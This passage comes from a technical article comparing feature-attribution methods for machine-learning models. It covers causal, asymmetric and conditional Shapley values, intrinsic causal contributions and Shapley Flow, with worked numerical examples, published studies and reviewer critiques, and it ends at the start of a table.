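At the halfway point, the model receives the value xᵢ, but the missing features have not yet changed in response. The direct part is the model's output at this point minus its output before xᵢ was added. The indirect part is the output after the missing features change minus the output at the halfway point. The two parts add up to the feature's usual contribution, and averaging each one over the feature orderings splits the whole Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

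The toy rental model from the first section, which adds 10 for summer and 20 for warmth, illustrates the direct and indirect parts. Suppose the season is added first. The expected prediction starts at 15. Setting the season to summer while keeping the chance of warmth at its year-round 50% raises the prediction to 20, so the season's direct part is 5. Letting the chance of warmth rise to its summer level of 90% raises the prediction to 28, so the season's indirect part is 8. Learning that the day is warm then adds the last 2 points, all of them direct.

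If temperature joins first, it adds 10 directly and nothing indirectly, because warming the air does not change the date. The season then adds 5 directly. Averaged over the two orders, the season gets 9 points of credit, 5 direct and 4 indirect, and temperature gets 6, all direct.

Marginal values have no indirect part because they draw M from the same overall distribution before and after feature i joins, which makes the halfway and after values identical for any model or graph. They therefore give no credit to a distant cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker whose effects the model detects through symptoms.

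The direct part of a causal value can differ from the marginal value, however. Both are 5 points for the season, but temperature has a marginal credit of 10 and a direct part of 6. When the season is already known, a warm summer day is hardly surprising, so there is less left for temperature to explain. Since the credits must add up to 15 under both methods, the season's 4 indirect points come out of temperature's share.

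A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues suspected that the indirect part of the formula was always zero. That is true for the numbers entered into a model, but not for real features that influence one another.

Conditional values can be split in the same way, by observing features instead of setting them, but the label "indirect effect" can then be false. In the fork, X₁ has a conditional credit of 2, all of which counts as indirect, although changing X₁ would affect neither X₂ nor the prediction. In both the conditional and causal versions, the indirect part combines all routes through the other features into one number, and another reviewer noted that it is not obvious how to divide that number when there are many routes.

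*Causal SHAP* (2025), a later method with a similar name, also distinguishes direct from indirect effects, but it does so by estimating the strength of each feature's causal paths to the outcome and using those strengths in the attribution. Its results are therefore not causal Shapley values in the sense used here.

### The bicycle-rental study

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on one real dataset, the daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days. It used the same seven features as the example from Jullum and colleagues in the first section, with the trend measured as a count of days and the time of year as a cosine and a sine.

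They placed the trend first in the causal order, the two seasonal variables second and the four weather variables last. They assumed that a common cause links the two seasonal variables. They were unsure how to draw the arrows among the weather variables, so they assumed that these variables influence one another. They also assumed that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. This is a rough approximation, because the day count determines both seasonal variables exactly through a nonlinear relationship, which a joint Gaussian distribution cannot represent.

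Across the test days, marginal values attributed most of the seasonal swing in rentals to temperature. Marginal credit varied over a much smaller range than causal credit for the cosine variable, which separates summer from winter, and over a larger range for temperature.

Heskes and colleagues then compared two days in 2012 with nearly the same temperature and nearly the same prediction. October 10 had a temperature of 13 degrees Celsius and a prediction of 6,117 rentals, and December 3 had 13.27 degrees and 6,241 rentals. (The first date may be a slip, because Bucur's slides and the code of a later rerun both have October 9.) The temperature and the prediction are low for October but high for December. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Symmetric causal values credited both temperature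 and season and still gave different explanations for the two days, which Heskes and colleagues consider the most natural result.

The credits compare each day with the average day, not the two days with each other. One reviewer objected that if the temperatures are alike, the season should account for the whole difference between the days, but their predictions differ by only 124 rentals.

More seriously, the comparison left out symmetric conditional values. Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, reran the study with them included and found them "extremely similar" to the symmetric causal ones on both days. On this evidence, an analyst without a causal graph would have reached the same "natural" explanation.

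The four-structure table suggests why. Season and weather form a chain, the weather variables form a cycle, and the model seems to respond much more to temperature than to the season. Conditional and causal values agree under these conditions. The study shows that marginal values leave out the season's influence on the weather, but it could not have shown much advantage for causal values over conditional ones. Showing that would require a fork or a confounder, or a model that relies heavily on both a cause and its effect.

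The comparison of the two days also makes temperature look less important relative to the season than it is, because it leaves out "feels like" temperature, which measures almost the same thing and shares its credit. When Olsen treated the two temperatures as a single feature, their joint causal credit ranged from about −1,000 to 1,000 rentals over the test days, compared with about −500 to 500 for each on its own.

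One reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues pointed out that the figure shows only two features on two days. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, some reviewers found the experiment "very sketchy". The summary also includes a request for complex cases in which crediting only the root cause would be wrong. The published supplement adds neural networks, but they learn only a logic function with two inputs.

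### Does norm theory favour causal credit?

Heskes and colleagues use norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, to argue that their explanations make more sense than the alternatives. According to this theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative. Shapley values similarly compare the prediction when a feature's value is known with the prediction when it is not, and the distribution used for the missing value defines what is normal. Kumar and colleagues also discuss this interpretation and cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, which found that people usually explain things to one another through contrasts.

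On this view, marginal values use a poor norm because they compare each day's temperature with temperatures from the whole year. Thirteen degrees is mild for December but cool for October, and marginal values ignore that difference.

The linear model allows a check on how far the argument reaches. Let x₁ be the season and x₂ the temperature, in a chain, and take two days with the same temperature, x₂ = 3, and so the same prediction of 6. On one day x₁ is 4, so the normal temperature is 2 and the day is warm for the season. On the other, x₁ is 8, the normal temperature is 4 and the day is cool for the season. The credits to season and temperature are:

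| | Warm for the season | Cool for the season |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 and 6 | 0 and 6 |
| Symmetric conditional | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| Symmetric causal | 2 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| Asymmetric causal | 4 and 2 | 8 and −2 |

Norm theory counts against marginal values, which don't distinguish between the days. But it doesn't favour symmetric causal values over conditional ones, because the two are identical here. The symmetric values also don't fully reflect the seasonal norm. On the cool day, temperature still gets a positive credit of 2, because one of the two orders compares it with the yearly average. Only the asymmetric values show that the temperature lowered the prediction relative to what was normal for the season.

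Norm theory is little help in the fork, where the conditional and causal rules do disagree. Warm air and summer normally go together, whichever causes the other. The causal rule gives temperature no credit because heating the air would not bring on summer, and this is a claim about interventions, not about what is normal. Relying on interventions follows from the decision to ask for total effects in the real world. A reviewer complained that the paper had not justified this decision. The reviewer said that the usual aim is to see how the model behaves without some features, and asked why one should intervene on the features that remain. Sijben answered that she wants the effect of the real features on the output. That is a reasonable choice of question, but someone checking a program for errors would choose a different one.

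Heskes and colleagues justify the symmetric average with a different idea, which they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causation by sampling over several possible scenarios. The season is set first in one scenario, and the temperature in another. A reviewer asked why imagining alternatives should amount to averaging over the orders in which features join, and the published paper gives no detailed answer. It does acknowledge a rival theory that people who look at a sequence of events give most of the credit or blame to the earliest cause. Heskes and colleagues conclude that the choice between the symmetric and asymmetric versions may depend on the context.

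Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, reject the scenario in which the effect, X₂, is set before its cause, X₁. They argue that X₂ may have its value in the explained case only because X₁ has its own, so forcing X₂ to that value without X₁ is not a coherent way to measure X₂'s contribution. In their example, X₁ lies between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and the outcome is the larger of the two. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, symmetric causal values assign 3/4 to X₁ and 5/4 to X₂. Sun and colleagues call this misleading because part of X₂'s credit comes from X₁'s influence on it.

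The same thing happens in the running example. Of the 4 points that X₂ receives in the chain, 2 are its own and 2 are half of what X₁ passed on to it. Whether this is a fault depends on the intended use. A city that could warm its streets in winter would want to know the full effect of temperature, whatever caused the warmth. Someone who wants to know why a particular December day was busy may prefer to count only the warmth that the season does not explain.

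### Evidence from users

Heskes and colleagues wrote in 2020 that user studies still had to test whether people find causal Shapley values more natural. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports a large user study, but it left out causal values, which need generative models or assumptions that often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases with one of eight other kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation.

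None of the eight made the participants' decisions more accurate. Conditional values, which take account of what normally goes together, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. For marginal values the increase was 11%, which is within the margin of error.

The clarity ratings indirectly test the argument from norm theory. If people want a feature's value compared with what is normal given the other features, they should find conditional values clearer than marginal ones. The two scored about the same, and both scored below the version that samples each missing feature separately. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the participants judged risk cases and saw no causal graph. A direct test would be to show people the same prediction with the causal arrow drawn in each direction, and check whether the way they divide the credit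 changes as the causal rule requires.

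## Should the earliest cause take the credit?

Symmetric methods, including symmetric causal Shapley values, average over every order in which features can be added. In the rental example, half of these orders add temperature before season, although season causally precedes temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values exclude such orders. Frye and colleagues designed them to include causal knowledge in an explanation without requiring a complete causal graph, which analysts rarely have for data with hundreds of features.

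### The case against symmetry

Under the conditional rule, the symmetry axiom applies when two features are equally informative about the prediction, whichever other features are known. Two features that carry no information qualify, but the null player condition already gives them zero credit. Frye and colleagues argue that other pairs usually qualify only when each feature exactly determines the other.

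Suppose a control system stores a copy, x₂, of a thermometer reading, x₁, and a model returns the copy. As in the earlier example of a copied feature, conditional values divide the credit of 1/2 evenly between the reading and the copy. Someone who knows that the reading causes the copy may prefer to give the reading the whole 1/2, which they can do by counting only the order in which x₁ joins first.

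A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Frye and colleagues found this argument "a bit circular". The argument identifies when symmetry forces an even split, but the claim that the cause deserves more is a separate premise, and someone who doesn't accept it has no reason to give up the axiom. The result is also a strange description of the program, because x₂ gets no credit even though it is the only feature the program reads. Another reviewer raised the similar worry that the explanation would favour the cause even if the model had learned nothing about which feature causes which.

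Frye and colleagues answer that their method lies between two extremes. Ordinary Shapley values use no knowledge of how the features arise, while causal inference tries to recover the whole process. Asymmetric Shapley values use whatever part of the process the analyst knows, so their credits describe the world as well as the model.

### Causes first or effects first

Asymmetric Shapley values allow the orders to have different weights:

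φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(i and all features before it in π) − v(all features before i in π) ]

The sum runs over every order π, and the weights w(π) are zero or positive and add up to 1. Setting every weight to 1/n! gives the ordinary Shapley value. Game theorists had studied this family for decades under the names "random-order values" and "quasivalues".

Every choice of weights preserves efficiency, linearity and the null player condition, so these axioms no longer determine a single answer. The reason for preferring one set of weights must come from outside the axioms.

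Frye and colleagues propose two choices. The distal choice allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and the proximate choice allows only the reverse. In the toy rental model, with the conditional rule, the 15 points for a warm summer day divide as follows:

| Orders that count | Credit to season | Credit to temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season first (distal) | 13 | 2 |
| Temperature first (proximate) | 1 | 14 |
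| Both equally (symmetric) | 7 | 8 |

The first feature added gets credit for everything it can predict alone, including through the information it carries about the other feature, and the second gets credit only for what remains.

Changing the order has no such effect under the marginal rule. The toy model adds up its two features, so the season gets 5 points and temperature 10 whichever feature joins first. Credit can move from an effect to its cause only if the value function uses the known cause to estimate the missing effect. Frye and colleagues use the conditional rule for this reason and to avoid impossible inputs.

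Several reviewers complained that the paper didn't explain why restricting the orders captures causation. Heskes and colleagues explain much of this. Conditional values go wrong when a known effect is used as evidence about a missing cause, which never happens in a causes-first order. If the causal order is complete and there are no hidden common causes, observing the earlier features gives the same expectations as setting them, so the conditional and causal rules give the same values.

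Effects-first orders have no such justification. Of temperature's 14 points in the table, 4 come from warmth being evidence about the date. Setting the temperature would not change the date, so the causal rule would give temperature only 10.

An analyst who knows only that one feature precedes the rest can give equal weight to every order that puts it first and no weight to the others. If the analyst knows the complete ordering, only that order gets any weight. Permitting fewer orders can also reduce the computation needed. *Más allá de Shapley* (2026) shows that in some settings asymmetric values can be computed exactly in polynomial time, although computing the ordinary values is #P-hard and so intractable in practice.

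### Income, genes and seizures

Frye and colleagues first tried the causes-first version on census data. They trained a neural network on 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 85% of the time. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which include marital status, education and occupation. Only one in every 495 possible orders does this.

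To explain the model's behaviour over the whole dataset, they averaged the credits for individual predictions. For each person, they divided up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so the averaged credits add up to a kind of accuracy, minus what the model would achieve with no features. The usual measure of accuracy instead counts how often the model's most likely answer is right.

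Marital status had a higher marginal value than relationship, a feature with categories such as "husband". These two closely linked features had equal conditional values. Sex had a fairly small conditional value but the largest asymmetric value, worth about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is considerable because 76% of the people belong to one class, so a model can reach 76% accuracy by always predicting that class.

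The result means that sex alone is highly informative about a person's predicted income, mainly because it is related to marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. The model need not rely heavily on the "sex" field, since sex could receive similar asymmetric credit in a network trained to ignore that field, provided the network made nearly the same predictions from the other features.

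Heskes and colleagues report a comparable result for a genetic cause. They trained a small neural network to distinguish healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. One of its seven features was the number of copies of APOE4, a gene variant that affects another feature, the protein amyloid beta. Marginal and symmetric causal values were similar because the features depended only weakly on one another. Asymmetric causal values separated people with different numbers of copies more clearly, since the gene received all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta.

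For recordings over time, chronological order seems the natural choice. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The network was right 98.3% of the time. When earlier steps had to join first, credit fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. Symmetric values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second.

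The symmetric values used the marginal rule and the asymmetric values used the conditional rule, so this comparison changes the rule as well as the order. The order is probably still the main reason for the difference. Most seizures last between 30 and 120 seconds, so each recording is an arbitrary slice of a seizure or of normal activity, and its steps are interchangeable. Any symmetric method would tend to spread the credit across them.

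For the same reason, the concentration of credit doesn't show that the start of a recording matters more. If the steps had to join in reverse order, most of the credit would presumably go to the end. One reviewer could see why the credit moved to the earlier steps but not why this made a better explanation.

The asymmetric credits can be read more narrowly, as the accuracy each time step adds once the model has seen the steps before it. To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a separate network for each time step, using only the data up to that point. The accuracies of these networks closely followed the running total of the asymmetric credits. An engineer could use that curve to decide how much of the signal a detector needs, and on these data a seventh of a second was nearly enough. A reviewer noted that to test a particular subset of features, training a single model on it could well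 take less computation than computing credits for the whole dataset.

### Gender after department

The fourth application, which concerns unresolved discrimination, reverses the order. Discrimination is unresolved when a sensitive attribute such as gender influences a decision through a route nobody has declared acceptable. A variable on an acceptable route is called a resolving variable. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, admissions at Berkeley. The university rejected women more often than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. If applicants choose freely, department is a resolving variable.

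Frye and colleagues simulated two versions of such a university. Both record gender, test score, department and admission. In the fair version, gender affects admission only through the choice of department, and 62% of men and 38% of women get in. In the unfair version, people at the university also recommend men more often than women, but the data do not record these referrals. The admission rates are then 64% and 36%, so the gap between men and women hardly distinguishes the two cases. (Frye and colleagues print a formula in their appendix that would admit more women in the fair version, apparently because of a slip in how they coded the departments.)

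They trained a neural network on each dataset and counted only the three of the six feature orders in which department comes before gender. Gender's credit was then the accuracy gained by adding an applicant's gender when the department was already known. This credit was essentially zero in the fair version and clearly positive in the unfair one. Symmetric values gave gender some credit in both and therefore could not distinguish the two versions.

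The test is attractive because it needs only a list of resolving variables. Under path-specific counterfactual fairness, which Kaddour and colleagues also describe, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's gender differed along the unfair routes only. This defines the problem more directly, but checking it requires a causal model of what would have happened to each individual.

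The simpler test can give a false positive. Suppose that strong candidates of both sexes prefer the competitive department. Department is then a common effect of gender and test score, so among applicants to the same department, gender carries information about the score. Gender would receive credit whenever it was added before the score, even if admission depended only on department and score. The simulation avoids this because its scores do not influence the choice of department. In real data, an auditor would need to put the test score before gender as well.

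Reviewers were more troubled by the reversal. Gender comes first in the census experiment and after department in the admissions experiment, although it causally precedes the other features in both. The conference's summary of the reviews of Frye and colleagues' paper lists when to use which order as an unaddressed concern. The experiments suggest a partial answer, which is to use causes-first orders to ask how much gender matters by any route and effects-first orders to ask what remains after accounting for the acceptable routes. Users cannot choose between these questions from the causal graph, because it is the same in both cases.

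### When the later feature gets more

Putting the cause first usually increases its credit, because the cause and its effect carry overlapping information and the first feature added gets credit for the overlap. However, some features are informative only in combination. The last one added then gets credit for the extra information they provide together, so putting the cause first gives more credit to the effect.

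Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which returns 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. If both features are random and independent, the average prediction is 1/2. It stays at 1/2 when only one feature is known, so the feature added last gets all the credit for the difference between the actual prediction and 1/2. When the prediction is 1, the symmetric credits are 1/4 each.

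Now suppose we add an arrow of strength zero from X₁ to X₂. The data and the model stay the same, but X₁ must join first, so the asymmetric credits become 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂. Reversing the arrow swaps the credits.

To examine the jump more closely, Heskes and colleagues let the strength of the link, ε, vary. The two features then have the same value with probability (1 + ε)/2. For the case in which both features are 0, the prediction is 0 and the credits are:

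| Strength ε | Symmetric causal, X₁ and X₂ | Asymmetric, X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| no arrow | −0.25 and −0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0 and −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.20 | 0 and −0.45 |
| 1 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |

Symmetric causal values change gradually as the link grows stronger, while asymmetric values jump as soon as the link appears. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in networks trained on 100 data points each, with 100 training runs for each link strength.

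The objection that nobody should draw an arrow of zero strength is fair when the order comes from firm knowledge, such as the dates of events. It is less convincing when an algorithm infers the graph from data, because a finite sample often cannot distinguish a weak link from none, so the credits would depend on the algorithm's threshold. However, the last row of the table supports the asymmetric values. With ε = 1, the features always match and the prediction is always 0, so there is nothing to explain, but symmetric causal values still give the features opposite credits.

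The problem is not limited to links of zero strength. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, measure a feature's credit by how much it reduces the variance of the outcome that remains unexplained. In a given order, a feature gets

(reduction from the feature alone) + (interaction with the features before it)

The interaction is the reduction from both features together minus the sum of their separate reductions. It is negative when their information overlaps and positive when they are more useful together. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal features and the outcome is (2X₁ + 2X₂)², the first explains 32 of the 128 units of variance and the second gets the other 96, even though the formula is symmetric in the two features. If the outcome is X₁ × X₂, the second gets all the variance.

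Kelen and colleagues found the same pattern in data on violent crime in American communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance on its own, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of their separate contributions, even though the two are strongly correlated (0.79). If age comes first, as the more plausible cause, marriage receives 15.12 points, well above what it explains alone, and an analyst looking for a root cause would pick the later variable.

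The proposed remedy is a generalized additive model, which predicts the outcome as a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. This model cannot represent most of these interactions. In the crime data, the two features then explain only 10.83% together, and marriage's share falls to 3.25 points. But an additive model can be less accurate. In data on air pollution in five Chinese cities, it left 83% of the variance unexplained, compared with 63% for an unrestricted model.

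Additive models don't completely remove the problem either. Suppose two instruments measure a weak signal A, and the same strong noise B enters their readings with opposite signs, so that X₁ = 0.1A + B and X₂ = 0.1A − B. If A and B are independent and have equal variance, either reading alone explains about 1% of the variance of A. Adding the readings cancels the noise and recovers A exactly, so the second instrument gets about 99% of the credit. Kelen and colleagues consider this case unnatural and found nothing like it in their data.

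They also applied the method to a mobile network, with 78 features in ten groups and an order based on engineers' advice. There, interactions that an additive model could not represent accounted for only 2.8 of the 52.1 units of variance explained. They conclude that asymmetric values generally perform well but are not always reliable for root-cause analysis.

### Hidden causes, and outcomes that cause features

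Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order cancels the method's benefits, and they say an expert should check the order. Even with a correct order, asymmetric conditional values credit X₁ when only a hidden common cause links it to X₂, as the four-structure table showed.

The same error can occur even when X₁ does cause X₂. Suppose the model is again 2x₂, with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and X₂ averages 2 among cases with X₁ = 4. If a hidden common cause accounts for half of that association, setting X₁ to 4 would raise the average of X₂ only to 1. Causes-first conditional values give 4 points to X₁ and 2 to X₂, while causes-first causal values give 2 and 4. The causal rule corrects the error, but the analyst needs to know how much of the association is causal and can't learn that from the causal order alone.

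Another difficulty arises when the outcome causes the features. Suppose the outcome is a disease that causes a fever, and the fever causes sweating. A causes-first order adds fever before sweating, so sweating gets no credit if it adds nothing once the fever is known. Sweating would get credit if nobody had recorded the fever. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls such cases "anti-causal" and notes that asymmetric values are sensitive to intermediate features such as the fever. Even so, a modified form of asymmetric values handled that paper's main example better than the other existing methods it discusses.

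### Whom do people blame?

If an explanation should match human judgement, it matters whether people blame the first cause in a chain or spread the blame. Heskes and colleagues cite Lewis's idea of imagined scenarios in support of spreading it. For the rival view, they cite Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997), which proposes that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given the events before it. Four experiments with college students supported this account.

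Spellman's rule is almost the asymmetric formula with only one permitted order, the order in which the events happened. It does not always favour the first event. If a spark makes a fire nearly certain and the later events merely follow, the spark changes the probability of fire most. But if two friends win a prize when their coins land on different sides, the first toss leaves their chance at 1/2 and the second decides whether they win. The rule therefore gives the second toss all the credit. Heskes and colleagues present the same split, 0 and 1/2, as a flaw in the XOR example.

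People often do pick the last event when the events in a sequence don't cause one another, so the uneven division may be natural. But it comes from the order of the tosses in time. Because the tosses don't cause one another, an analyst who took the order from a causal graph would still give each toss 1/4.

People's causal judgments also depend on blame, which fits neither the first-cause view nor an even split. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) found that people named a speeding driver as the main cause of his accident more often if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present for his parents. In another study in the paper, four acts led to a bad outcome, and people gave the most blameworthy act the greatest causal role. When two people do the same thing one after the other, observers tend to pick the later person as the cause, but this preference almost disappears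 if only the earlier person broke a norm.

All Shapley values leave out motives and norms of conduct unless they affect the prediction. The experiments also concerned stories about events, often with somebody to blame, rather than credit for a model's inputs. The results make Spellman's step-by-step comparison plausible for sequences of events, but they give little support to a general rule that the earliest cause should get the credit.

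### One feature's gain is another's loss

Moving to a causes-first order raises the season's credit for the warm summer day from 7 to 13 and lowers temperature's from 8 to 2. The changes must cancel because efficiency fixes the total at 15, whichever orders count. Any choice of weights that gives a cause more credit therefore gives the other features less in total.

This would not matter if the credits reported each feature's total effect. Setting the season to summer raises the expected prediction from 15 to 28, an effect of 13. Setting the temperature to warm raises it from 15 to 25, an effect of 10. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 23. The extra 8 points are the season's effect through temperature, which both figures include.

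A method whose values must sum to exactly 15 points cannot report both effects in full. Causes-first values keep the season's 13 points and leave temperature with 2. Those 2 points measure how much this day's warmth adds beyond the warmth already expected in summer. The model adds 20 points for a warm day, and 90% of summer days are warm, so one would expect 18 of those points from the season alone. Reading the remaining 2 as the benefit of warming the day would underestimate that benefit by a factor of five.

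## How can what a variable adds be separated from what it passes on?

Suppose train A runs late. Train B waits for A's passengers, so it runs late too and delays train C. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, ask how much of C's delay B itself contributed. They compare C's delay with what it would have been if B had added nothing to the delay it inherited from A. If they instead compared it with C's delay when B is on time, they would also attribute to B the delay that came from A.

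In an invented example, the timetable leaves 5 minutes between A's arrival and B's departure, and 4 minutes between B's arrival and C's departure. A arrives 12 minutes late, so B leaves 7 minutes late. B loses another 3 minutes on the way and arrives 10 minutes late, so C leaves 6 minutes late. If B had been on time, C would have left on time, so B's whole effect on C is 6 minutes. If B had only passed on its 7 minutes, C would have left 3 minutes late, so B's own contribution is the other 3 minutes, the part that the people running B can do something about.

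In a second example, author A writes the first section of a document, B adds the second and C adds the third. Each author's own contribution is one section. But B could have rewritten A's section, and C could have rewritten both earlier ones, so in terms of ordinary interventions C has the most influence and A the least. Janzing and colleagues regard both ways of measuring contribution as legitimate. If C finds mistakes in A's section, C may blame A for making them and B for not correcting them.

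Their third example explains why they still focus on what each variable adds. The driver of a bank's money van could steal the money, which gives the driver great influence over the bank's revenue in the interventional sense. But an economist explaining the revenue would mention the driver only if such thefts happened with noticeable probability, and would then add the losses to the model as a noise term.

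### Intrinsic causal contribution

In a structural causal model, whatever a variable adds to its inherited value is its noise term. Janzing and colleagues define the intrinsic causal contribution of each variable in three steps:

1. Substitute the equations into one another until the target is a function of noise terms only, Xₙ = F(N₁, …, Nₙ).
2. For each group S of noise terms, let v(S) be minus the uncertainty about the target that remains, on average, when those terms are known. Uncertainty can mean variance or Shannon entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits (a fair coin flip has one bit).
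3. Calculate the Shapley value of each noise term and credit it to the term's variable.

The contributions are never negative and add up to the target's whole uncertainty. The noise terms are independent and have no causes within the model, so observing a noise term has the same consequences as setting it. Conditional and causal value functions therefore give the same contributions here.

Unlike the attributions in earlier sections, these divide the variation across many cases, not the departure of one case from the average. For trains, Janzing and colleagues think this is the right target. A large average delay is a fault in the timetable, whereas a delay that varies a lot points to problems in running the train. (The same noise terms can also help to explain a single abnormal event.)

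A chain of three variables illustrates the method. Let X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = X₂ + N₃, where each noise term has variance 1. Substitution gives X₃ = N₁ + N₂ + N₃, which has variance 3. Learning any one noise term removes 1 unit of that variance, whichever of the others are already known, so each variable contributes 1.

Janzing and colleagues also consider a version based on ordinary interventions, with v(S) defined by the variance that remains after setting the variables in S. Setting X₁ alone reduces the variance from 3 to 2. Setting X₂ reduces it to 1, whether or not X₁ is also set. X₁ therefore removes 1 if it is set first and 0 if it is set second, while X₂ removes 2 if first and 1 if second. Averaging over the two orders gives 1/2 for X₁ and 3/2 for X₂.

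| Variance of X₃ credited to | X₁ | X₂ | N₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic contribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary interventions | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Intrinsic contribution, X₂ copies X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary interventions, X₂ copies X₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the last two rows, N₂ is zero, so X₂ equals X₁. The interventional version still gives X₂ half the credit, because in one of the two orders X₂ is set while X₁ is free to vary. Symmetric causal Shapley values split credit between a cause and its effect for the same reason.

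Averaging over all groups of noise terms prevents a variable's influence from jumping when a very weak arrow is removed. A simpler definition fixes X₂'s direct causes and measures how much its remaining randomness affects the target. This correctly gives zero influence to a variable that only copies its cause, but it allows such jumps. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin flips and the target X₃ is their XOR. If X₁ has even the weakest arrow to X₂, the definition fixes X₁, so X₂ determines X₃ completely and has an influence of one bit. Without the arrow, X₁ varies freely and X₂'s influence is zero.

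### Redrawing the noise

Experimenters usually can't observe the noise terms, let alone set them. Janzing and colleagues therefore reinterpret the method as an experiment on the variables themselves, which they call a structure-preserving intervention. The experimenter looks at the values of a variable's direct causes, draws a new noise value at random from its usual distribution, and sets the variable to the value its equation gives for those causes and that noise.

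For train B, this means keeping the 7 inherited minutes and replacing the 3 added ones with a random draw from B's usual added delays. An ordinary intervention would replace all 10. The experimenter needs to know B's equation and noise distribution, but not the noise that actually occurred. The replacement also leaves the joint distribution of all the delays unchanged. Since the experimenter chose the new noise at random, any association between it and C's delay must be an effect of B.

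The two kinds of intervention allow different alternatives. A structure-preserving intervention treats the rule that B waits for A's passengers as fixed. Someone who thinks B should have left without them regards waiting as a choice, and so can blame B for all 10 minutes.

### Models that fit the same data but divide it differently

The main objection is that two models with the same causal graph and the same data can give different contributions. Let X and Y be fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1, with an arrow from X to Y. Y is the XOR of X and a random bit N in one model, and N itself in the other. In both models, X and Y are independent.

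In the XOR model, learning X alone reveals nothing about Y, but learning X once N is known removes the whole bit of uncertainty about Y. The contribution of X is therefore 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. In the other model it is 0. Experiments that set X could not distinguish the models either, because Y would remain a fair coin flip in both. The models differ only in their counterfactuals, such as whether this particular Y would have been different if X had been different.

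Janzing and colleagues reply with an example from encryption. Let X be a text in binary code, N a random secret key, and Y the encrypted text, formed by combining X and N bit by bit with XOR. Without the key, Y is statistically independent of X. But the text still contributes to Y, since anyone with the key could recover X from Y. A method that gave the same answer for both models would miss this contribution.

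The reply shows that the difference between 1/2 and 0 can be real, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only data decide which of the two to report. We know the mechanism in encryption because somebody designed it, but we don't know the mechanism behind most social or biological data.

In practice, analysts most often assume the additive form from the first section, Y = g(X) + N, because they can then estimate both g and the noise from data. Sun and colleagues object that a causal graph and observational data generally do not determine the noise terms without such an assumption, so their own method avoids them.

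The contributions also depend on which variables the model includes. If an analyst leaves X₁ out of the three-variable chain, X₁'s noise becomes part of X₂'s noise, and the contribution of X₂ rises from 1 to 2. In the same way, someone who has never heard of author A will credit author B with A's section. Janzing and colleagues accept this dependence as a consequence of the idea.

Contributions can also change when a variable in the middle is left out, which is harder to defend. Suppose X is a random sign, +1 or −1, Y is X times a second random sign, and Z is Y times a third. We learn nothing about Z unless we know all three signs, so each contributes 1/3 of Z's variance. If we drop Y from the model, the second and third signs merge into one noise term, and the contribution of X rises to 1/2, even though X and its effect on Z haven't changed. Adding an exact copy of a variable, by contrast,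 leaves the other contributions the same, because the copy has no noise of its own.

The paper is purely theoretical, so the case for the method rests on these examples and not on any test with data.

### Shapley Flow

Intrinsic contributions show what each variable adds but not the route by which it reaches the target. Another group of methods credits the arrows of the causal graph instead of its variables. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, treat each arrow as a channel that sends a variable's current value to the next variable. Removing an arrow means that the receiving variable goes on using an old value from a reference case. The method compares the prediction for the case at hand with the prediction for the reference case as follows:

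1. Start with every variable at its reference value, and put the arrows leaving each variable in some order.
2. Send the new value of a starting variable along its first arrow, recalculate the next variable, and continue until the change reaches the prediction. Finish all the routes that begin with one arrow before starting on the next, which is known as depth-first search.
3. Each time a route reaches the prediction, credit every arrow on that route with the resulting change.
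4. Average the credits over all possible orders.

The averaging matters when variables interact. If the model returns 1 when either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, then removing either arrow alone doesn't change the output. Both inputs would therefore get no credit if each were judged only by removing its own arrow.

This example uses the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ from the earlier section on the direction of causation. X₁ causes X₂, and setting X₁ to 4 raises the expected value of X₂ to 2. Here x₂ is 3, so its noise is 1. The prediction is 10, and the reference prediction is 0.

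| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
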